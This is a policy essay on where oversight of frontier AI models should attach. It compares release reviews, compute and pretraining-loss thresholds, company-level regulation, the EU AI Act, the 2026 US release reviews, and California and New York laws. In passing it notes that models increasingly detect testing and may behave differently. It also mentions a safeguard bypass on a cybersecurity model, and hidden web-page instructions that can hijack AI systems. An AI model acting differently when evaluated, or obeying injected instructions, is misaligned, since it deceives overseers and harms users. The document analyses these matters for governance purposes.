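# Where oversight should attach when frontier AI models are built by large organizations

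## The lone creator and the organizations that build frontier models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small number of companies build them, using large staffs, chips that they buy or rent, and a great deal of outside money. Governments that want to influence this work must decide where their rules should apply. They can regulate the model and its release, the company that builds it, the suppliers of chips and cloud computing, particular people inside the company, or the ways customers use the model. Companies face a similar choice when they set up their own boards, safety committees and approval procedures. These points of oversight differ in leverage, which here means an overseer's power at a given point to change whether or how anyone builds or uses a model.

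If a single inventor made each model, a regulator could go straight to the inventor. In much fiction, a lone inventor does build the machine. In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), the tormented inventor Rotwang builds a robot double of a woman named Maria to sow chaos. *From Mary Shelley to Netflix*, a survey of how European culture has presented neuroscience and its machines, likens him to the archetypal mad scientist. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of bioengineers in science fiction films, traces this archetype to the medieval image of the alchemist and connects it with a widespread impression that scientists work "alone and in isolated laboratories".

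Cave, Dihal and colleagues at Cambridge made the first large count of AI makers on screen in *Who Makes AI?* (2023), a study of gender. They began with 1,413 popular or prize-winning films and found AI in 142 of them, released between 1920 and 2020. Of these, 86 had at least one identifiable maker, for a total of 116 makers. They coded a third of the makers (38) as geniuses, 37 of them male, and found 19 films in which a male maker set out to create artificial life.

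The researchers did not count how many makers worked alone, so their study cannot show how common the lone creator is. But the films averaged about 1.3 makers each, which suggests that few had research teams. Yet in 32 of the films the AI was a corporation's product, and in 10 of those 32 no individual scientist was in charge. Screenwriters have evidently long known that companies build these machines, but they tend to represent the company with one person. In *Ex Machina* (2014), for example, the AI scientist Nathan Bateman is chief executive of a search-engine firm and has spent part of his immense wealth on a remote house where he can work on his AI projects in private.

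Cave and colleagues also found that 56 of the 142 films didn't clearly show or mention anyone as having made the AI. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, who cited *The Terminator* most often, likewise associated stories about AI with "invisible programmers". Stories without a maker are no more helpful to a regulator than stories about a lone genius, because they leave nobody to regulate.

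Business writers similarly identify real companies with one person. The investment firm InterCapital titled a 2026 note on the share offering of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, "Meet the father of Claude". In August 2026, after a series of executive departures at OpenAI, The Verge ran the headline "It's Greg Brockman's OpenAI now", which Parekh (2026) discussed in *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman*. Brockman is OpenAI's president and one of several co-founders. Founders may be partly responsible for this focus on one person. In a University of Cambridge statement, Stephen Cave argued that technologists such as Elon Musk have deliberately modelled "genius" personas on film characters such as Iron Man, though the film count has no bearing on that claim.

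The founder headlines are right that control of a company can be far more concentrated than the work. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects a majority of the board. It is harder to determine who makes the decisions inside such a structure than who holds the votes.

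### Names, staff and money

Rotwang built his robot alone, but the technical reports that some companies publish with new models credit hundreds or thousands of people. Google named more than 3,000 contributors in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5. Meta named more than 500 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the Chinese company DeepSeek named about 200 in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

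The range from 200 to 3,000 probably reflects how the companies give credit as much as how much labor was involved. DeepSeek's list includes data annotators and business and compliance staff as well as researchers and engineers. Meta separated core contributors, who worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project, from others who may have worked on it for only a fifth. A name on such a list therefore shows that someone took part, but not that the model would have turned out differently without them.

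Company headcounts have the opposite fault, since they include sales and support staff. They are still large and growing fast. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figures from the company's registration filing. Fortune (2025) put the number at about 2,300 in December 2025, so the staff more than doubled in ten months. OpenAI has no comparable count, but it planned to roughly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee*, a commentary page and a much weaker source than a filing. A few years earlier, both companies were small. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, gave OpenAI 770 employees and Anthropic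 300, when each had at least doubled within the year.

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated how the development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, was divided between staff, hardware and energy. Research staff, including their equity in the company, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, hardware for 47% to 67%, and energy for most of the small remainder. Without equity, the staff share fell to between 19% and 33%. They worked out staff numbers partly from published contributor lists, so their estimates have the same weaknesses as those lists.

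Those models are now several generations old. The closest to a current figure is Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, which EconoTimes gives as $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure. Personnel made up about 26% of the two combined. This does not show that the share has fallen since 2024, because the personnel figure covers the whole company, including sales and legal staff, and the compute figure covers answering customers' requests as well as training. The personnel figure also includes stock-based pay, which Anthropic said accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase in its personnel expenses, compared with $510 million for cash pay. Compute was the larger expense in both sets of figures, and Anthropic expects to buy much more of it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the company's success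 as dependent on access to computing power.

No one person builds a frontier model, and no one person could pay for it. But the 5,300 employees may not all matter equally, and a regulator may not need to care about all of them. A small core might still be very hard to replace, and pay offers some indirect evidence that companies think so. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year. Kabir also calculates that Anthropic's compensation expenses in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $107,000 per employee per month, and infers that very high pay is not confined to a handful of famous recruits. That may be right, but the average can't establish it, because a few very large stock awards would raise it. The same problem applies to the average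 in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026), which reports that 110 people cost the subsidiary £258 million that year, mostly in salaries and share awards.

A company may offer a researcher very high pay because nobody else can do the work, or because the researcher can do it six months sooner than a competitor's team. In a race between companies, even a few months might be worth a billion dollars. The difference matters to an overseer because the researcher's refusal could stop a model in the first case but would only delay it in the second.

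Headcounts may also become a poorer guide as AI does more of the labor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineering, meaning the code, the infrastructure and the supervision of training, as one of two broad categories of work that go into a frontier model. Anthropic's own models now do much of the coding. The share is 80% according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and over 90% according to The Decoder. The Decoder also describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. That scenario does not settle whether small groups can build a frontier model today, but it is a reason to be careful with any rule that uses the number of employees to decide whom it covers.

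### From chips to release

Different people act at each stage of building and releasing a frontier model. First, a few firms design and manufacture the chips, cloud companies buy them in bulk and rent them out, and the developer's executives sign the contracts. A company that supplies AI chips or rents out access to them is a compute provider. Compute providers can also be investors; OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $30 billion from the chip designer Nvidia and $50 billion from Amazon, which runs a large cloud business. The developer's staff then collect and filter data, often with outside contractors who write or grade examples. In pretraining, engineers run a model through a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, until it becomes good at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on a large cluster of chips. Research teams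 then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that pretraining was once thought to take roughly 99% of the computation, and that by mid-2025 industry observers put the later stages at 10% to 20%, with further growth expected. Safety teams test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, sometimes with outside evaluators or government institutes. Meanwhile, the company's own staff may already be using the model to write code or do research, which is called internal deployment. The last stage is release, usually approved by executives, when the company makes the model available to outsiders. Most companies sell access to a model that stays on servers under their control, while others release an open-weight model, publishing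 the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. The order is looser in practice, because testing goes on during training and a model in internal use may help to build the next one.

People at each stage know different things. The cloud company knows how many chips a customer has rented but may have little idea what the customer is training. The safety team knows what the model did in its tests but may have no vote on the release date. With so many contributors, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

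### Terms for describing a rule

Debates about AI rules often go wrong over a few words, including "frontier." *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models, a class of general-purpose models that take large amounts of data and computation to produce and can power many different applications. Because this definition is relative, the models it covers change over time. The California report's examples from March 2025 included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Here, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, and a frontier developer is an organization that trains such models.

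A statute that referred to models "near the highest capability" would be hard to apply, so lawmakers have looked for something they can measure. They usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and the figure that recurs in legislation is 10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion.

Measuring the computation used to train a model requires deciding what to include. Developers often use one model to generate training data for another, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computation spent generating that data should count. They ask the same about training runs that fail and restart from an earlier point, and about experimental techniques that yield no gain. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but they would have to do so explicitly, and two states might well choose different answers.

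A rule's trigger is the measurable condition that brings someone under it, and its duties are what it then requires of them. The two are easy to distinguish in California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Its trigger was a property of the model, namely training that used more than 10^26 operations and, after an amendment, cost at least $100 million. Its duties fell on the developer, which would have had to submit a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

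The point of attachment is the person, organization, object or decision on which a rule places its duties. Under SB 1047 that was mostly the developer, but people commonly call the bill model-based regulation because its trigger was a property of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose replacing that trigger with a property of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or compute, and broadening the duties to cover what the company does as a whole. One could accept either change and reject the other.

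No trigger is exact, and Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They advise lawmakers to decide what a rule is for before choosing the number. Training compute could be a reasonable measure for a rule about what a model might be able to do, while the number of users might be a better one for a rule about harm to the public.

### Five tests of leverage

We can compare the possible points of attachment for oversight by asking the same five questions about each. These questions cover most of what people disagree about, and a point that does well on one may do badly on another.

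Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten, and one of these, Anthropic, has about 5,300 employees. An agency with a hundred staff can get to know ten companies properly. Users are far more numerous. In February 2026, OpenAI counted more than 9 million paying business users of ChatGPT alone. However, a regulator that deals with the same few firms for years can come to depend on them for its information and staff.

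The points where oversight could attach also differ in how visible they are to an overseer. A public release is easy to see, but a decision made in a meeting to skip a test leaves little trace outside the company. Training compute is between the two, since outsiders can estimate it but often only the developer knows it. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, could not say whether OpenAI's o1 and o3 had crossed 10^26 operations. Law can change how much is visible. Anthropic's headcount and compute spending became public in detail because securities law requires a company to disclose such information before it sells shares to the public.

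Where oversight should attach also depends on whether a developer could build the model without a given actor. If it could, that actor's refusal, whether voluntary or ordered by a regulator, would do little more than delay the developer. Frontier developers currently need very large numbers of advanced chips, which come from a small group of suppliers. Most individual engineers are replaceable, though a few may not be, judging by the pay figures. Customers collectively supply the revenue, but no single customer is necessary, and the model already exists by the time customers appear.

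The fourth test is whether an overseer can act before the harm occurs. An overseer who intervenes when a company orders its chips acts very early but knows almost nothing about what the eventual model will do, while waiting for user complaints provides much more information but may be too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that dangerous properties, if they emerge, will often do so during training, when they are also hardest to assess. Some harms might come from internal deployment before any release, and a check at release would miss them.

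Finally, there is the question of whether a sanction would change what anyone does. A $10 million fine would equal about two hours of revenue for Anthropic, which took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Kabir. For an employee on the company's average compensation, the same fine would equal nearly eight years' pay, unless the company paid it. An order that stops a release or cuts off a supply of chips could cost a developer far more than most fines. The sanction also has to reach somebody with power over the decision. A ruinous fine on an engineer who had built one part of the data pipeline would hurt the engineer without changing the release date.

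## The case for overseeing the model and its release

If the danger lies in the model, the obvious time to intervene is just before outsiders get it. Someone who wants help breaking into a hospital's network needs a capable model, and the harm to the hospital doesn't depend on the developer's size or ownership. Each frontier developer releases only a few such models a year, so a fairly small agency could examine all of them. By the planned release date, the agency can test a finished model that the public doesn't have yet. If an official blocks the release, everyone can see whether the company complies.

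The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. It is weaker for dangers that arise while only the company's own staff are using the model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticizes recent practice but calls security review before release reasonable in principle, and points out that governments have reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades.

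An agency that can examine ten models can't examine every model that a university lab posts online, so the rule needs a trigger that determines which models it covers. Ideally the trigger would closely track how dangerous a model is, and developers would know in advance whether the rule applied to them. If the trigger is training compute, developers can generally know in advance, but compute tracks danger less closely.

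### Counting the computation

Lawmakers chose to measure compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, adds that developers can estimate compute before a training run starts, while tests of the finished model have to wait until the run ends. Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of expert workshops in 2023, also saw an advantage for competition. A high threshold would automatically exempt small developers, because the most compute-intensive models of the time cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

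The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it classes such a model as posing systemic risk. The European Commission can also give a model below that threshold the same classification, on grounds such as benchmark results or the number of users. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the classification shouldn't apply.

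Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation and inform the companies that build on the model, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. A provider whose model is trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The EU therefore uses a property of the model to decide who has duties, but none of these duties requires the Commission's approval before a release.

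The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order providers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these powers, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has also obtained access by negotiation. According to PPC Land, it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to the company's Mythos model at the start of June, two months before its enforcement powers began.

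The American figure, 10^26, is ten times higher. It comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of models above that line to report to the government. The order also set a line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, on the theory that a much smaller model could be dangerous in that field. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 1047 adopted the 10^26 figure, and state laws on developers have since reused it.

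Meta's largest Llama 3 model shows how the count works. Training a model of this type takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Two of these go into predicting the token and four into calculating how to adjust the parameters. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or roughly 3.8 × 10^25, operations. That is nearly four times the European figure and less than two fifths of the American one.

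But if Meta had generated all that text with another model of the same size, the synthetic data would have added a third to the training compute, since generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. A first training attempt that failed halfway through would have added another half. The total would be about 7 × 10^25, which would not move the model across either threshold. However, a developer whose final run took 6 × 10^25 would reach 1.1 × 10^26 with the same proportional additions, and whether an American rule applied would then depend only on what was counted. The preamble to the EU Act includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the count, but it is less clear about failed runs.

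Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's output, can change the answer far more. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^23 operations. If the Llama model had written those tokens, generating them would have taken another 8 × 10^23, more than four times as much as the training. Adding the Llama model's own training would bring the total to about 3.9 × 10^25, over 200 times the first figure. The largest figure surely overstates what the small model can do, but the smallest leaves out most of the computation that made it good. If the large model belongs to a competitor, the small model's developer may have no idea what the total is.

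A threshold on training compute leaves out inference compute, which a model uses when it answers questions. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the same model often does better when it can use more inference compute on a question, so its abilities can differ while its training compute stays the same.

Developers may also arrange their work to stay under a compute threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large transactions into smaller ones. Even without evasion, better training methods let developers do more with the same compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models it was meant to cover. This may already have happened to the 10^26 threshold. In December 2026, an Anthropic co-founder said that most Claude models released that year,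 including some that advanced the frontier, had used less compute than that, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have covered capable models that needed little compute, because it also applied to any model that developers could reasonably expect to match the performance of a 10^26 model from 2024. The final version dropped that alternative and added the $100 million cost floor. A model had to pass both the compute and cost tests, so large training runs would have become exempt once their cost fell below the floor. The final version seems the worse choice for a law about mass casualties, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when chips get cheaper.

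De Mooy would keep compute as an easy first check for deciding which models officials should examine, and would base the final decision on tests. That seems right, provided that somebody also examines some of the models below the compute threshold. The company-level trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would also avoid much of the accounting.

### Dangerous abilities and pretraining loss

The most direct trigger for oversight is a dangerous ability in the model itself. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a developer might test for such an ability. Evaluators ask novices to simulate the central steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much more often the assisted group succeeds. Some developers have published frameworks in which they name, before testing, the abilities that would pose an intolerable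 risk without sufficient safeguards.

Such tests measure something much closer to what people fear than an operation count does. However, a developer can't run them until it has a model to test, and De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict before the end of a training run whether they will face a review. Choosing the tests is also difficult. Toner and Fist thought in 2023 that it was too early to write any tests into law because there was no agreed set, and a test for cyberattacks doesn't measure what a model can do in biology. A newer problem is that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and might behave differently.

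In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested a measure from an earlier stage of development. After pretraining, researchers can give a model unseen text and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity expresses the same quantity without the logarithm. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

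Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's own test data, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a specific milestone. This approach is attractive because nobody has to guess which dangerous ability will appear. It is also somewhat urgent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's data on 13 models that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

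Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which the Japanese site oaoage summarized in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss doesn't reflect what a model gains later from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. And a limit on pretraining would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

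The figures that oaoage reproduces are strong evidence of the first drawback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

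*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of the second drawback. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Since this model gives Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite, and it would pass every limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones. Honest comparisons between companies are also hard. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) observes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token without making the model any better. Measuring loss per character of a shared text would remove that distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily.

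They are more worried about what companies would do while waiting. Researchers would keep finding better training methods, and a company that later abandoned the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could catch up very quickly. They still favor Pachocki's proposal, because even a temporary delay gains time and companies could tighten a weak standard later. But the proposal depends on a competent outside adjudicator, and Pachocki didn't name one. Without one, each company would judge its own compliance with a promise it made to its competitors.

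### The American release reviews of 2026

In the same year, the US government began to intervene in releases directly. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had greatly improved abilities in cybersecurity, including hacking. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The order also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing,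 preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, well before the benchmark was due, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The order also applied to its own foreign employees (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026), so an order about access can also restrict use inside the developer.

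According to Anthropic, officials were concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. The government never published the order, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders can't check either side's account.

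On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request but objected publicly. According to the intelligence firm Stratfor, OpenAI said it did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default". The same day, Anthropic said the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of approved organizations.

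The export controls on Anthropic's models ended on June 30. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that a license was "no longer required" to export them. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after agreeing to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). A week later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. In early August, officials finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it.

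Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He had made the argument at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by his think tank, the Center for American Progress. In his view, no single step amounts to licensing, but after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as optional. The criticism extends beyond the president's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the administration, described the order in June as creating an involuntary preapproval regime.

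The label is well supported, though it fits the two companies differently. Lutnick's letter implies that Anthropic literally needed a license for 18 days. OpenAI received only a request. Conner is certain that OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind when it agreed. That is likely, but OpenAI may also have wanted to keep the government as a customer and ally. Either way, within weeks a few officials changed how two of the world's leading AI companies released their best models. Few other points of oversight have shown such clear leverage.

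The episode also shows that this leverage is imprecise. An order about foreign nationals also took the models away from every American customer, and De Mooy notes that organizations such as hospitals and banks learned without warning that the government could cut off a supplier they depended on. The review also did not catch a danger before release, since Fable 5 was already on sale.

### Secret power and the statutory alternative

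The main objection to this kind of oversight is that whoever has the power to approve a release can abuse it. When the administration issued its order against Fable 5, it was also fighting Anthropic in court, and the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March. Conner concedes that the order may have been entirely justified, but because the reasons are secret, outsiders can't tell whether it was a security decision or a reprisal. He imagines a government that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuses the other, or that holds back one company's model while allowing a release by a rival in which the president's family has invested.

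Incompetence may be as likely as malice. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico, according to PYMNTS, that a lack of preparation and expert hiring had led to an "almost vibes-based system". A writer for the Foundation for American Innovation went further and doubted that even the administration knew what a company would have to do to win approval. On the day of the order, the ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) also carried a warning from one of its scholars that voluntary review could turn into gatekeeping that favors established companies.

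Outsiders have found the secrecy hard to undo. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued in September to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

Defenders of release review reply that these are faults of an improvised system, and that Congress could write a better one. De Mooy proposes published criteria for which models face review, a maximum review period, and release by default when it expires. Officials would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes and give written reasons, and a developer could appeal to a different authority. She answers the claim that security requires secrecy by pointing out that for decades the government published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that triggered export controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The NYU Stern Center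 for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) also treats the June order's capability benchmark as a sound basis for a mandatory system.

Anthropic, which had the most reason to resent the government's power to block deployments, also wants that power written into law. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it said that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a transparent and fair statutory process. This is some evidence that developers could accept a statute, though a large company can afford a review that might put a small one out of business.

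The Constitution may require much of this anyway. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections even if they don't. When the government licenses speech, courts have long required clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge.

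A statute would address the objection about secrecy better than the one about politics. Published criteria make a reprisal harder to disguise, but the officials applying them would still answer to the president, and judges tend to defer to the executive on national security. Congress would also have to change the export-control powers that the Commerce Department used in June, or an administration that disliked the new procedure could use them to avoid it. Conner wants disclosure and court review to apply whichever legal authority an administration uses. Without that provision, the rest of the statute might have little effect.

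De Mooy's default is the hardest part to get right. If a model goes on sale whenever the reviewers run out of time, officials can't block it by doing nothing, which protects a company that is out of political favor. But an understaffed agency would then let dangerous models go on sale by missing its deadlines. The default's safety depends on whether the government can hire enough people who can test a frontier model in 30 days.

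## The case for overseeing the company

Even a well-staffed release review can examine only the model that a company submits. Suppose spies steal an unpublished training method from a developer and use it to build a powerful model abroad. Tests of the developer's own models would not have revealed the problem, because the weakness was in how the company guarded its secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue from cases like this that lawmakers should regulate the large companies that develop AI rather than particular models. They also imagine a developer that screens new employees so badly that one of them sabotages its safety systems, and another that quietly abolishes an internal body meant to prevent such failures.

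One argument for overseeing frontier companies is that they change more slowly than their models. Models change every few months, so a rule that defines them by their technical properties soon goes out of date. Spending is also easier for legislators to follow than a technical dispute about, say, synthetic data. A spending threshold would probably have covered Anthropic throughout its rapid growth since 2024.

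Danger can also come from how a company combines its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with one model that is a very capable agent but knows no secret biology, and another that is a much weaker agent but knows some. Neither would look especially alarming in a test, yet together they might help someone make a weapon. Several dozen small models working in parallel raise the same difficulty, since each might fall below any compute threshold.

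American law regulates banks as firms but requires approval for each drug. A pill that is safe when it leaves the factory usually stays safe whatever its manufacturer does next, but a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a sound product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because its developer must keep up with new ways of bypassing its safeguards and with hidden instructions on web pages that can hijack it. The contrast is slightly overstated, since drug regulators also inspect factories. And AI examiners lack the few well-understood numbers, such as capital and loan losses, that bank examiners use to judge how close a firm is to failure.

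Regulating the company also avoids the need to define a "new" model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, and a duty to report each release must specify which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company might instead report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and report especially risky decisions as it makes them. They also warn against rules that apply only once a model shows a dangerous property, because developers would have a reason not to look for one.

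Their sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They deliberately leave the duties open. At a minimum, a company might have to disclose its riskiest activities. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and the strictest version they mention resembles the constant inspection of nuclear power plants.

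### What three states require

Ball and Ramakrishnan also described a compromise, in which a model's training compute would trigger the rule but the duties would cover the company's conduct more broadly. American states have since passed laws of roughly this kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

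California law requires every frontier developer in the state to publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous abilities, protect the parameters of unreleased models and govern themselves. The law also covers whistleblowers and the internal use of models.

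These duties address two of Ball and Ramakrishnan's three cases fairly well. If a company abolished a safety committee described in its framework, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also address insiders who might tamper with a model's parameters. But the list of required topics doesn't include unpublished training methods, so the act largely doesn't cover the theft of an algorithm.

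Most of the duties still concern "frontier models" as the act defines them. A large developer that releases a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations does not have to produce a transparency report for it, however capable the model is. This gap may already matter a great deal, since Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less compute than that.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and only large developers are liable. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 12 minutes. That amount alone is unlikely to change a release date, although several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit might worry customers more than the fine would.

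An earlier version of the bill was stricter. A committee first added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid burdening small startups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Lawmakers then raised it to $500 million in response to opposition, according to a later Assembly analysis. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them.

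New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined its coverage by two figures together, 10^26 operations and compute costs of more than $100 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version adopts California's coverage instead. Its duties to publish and report are also similar to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

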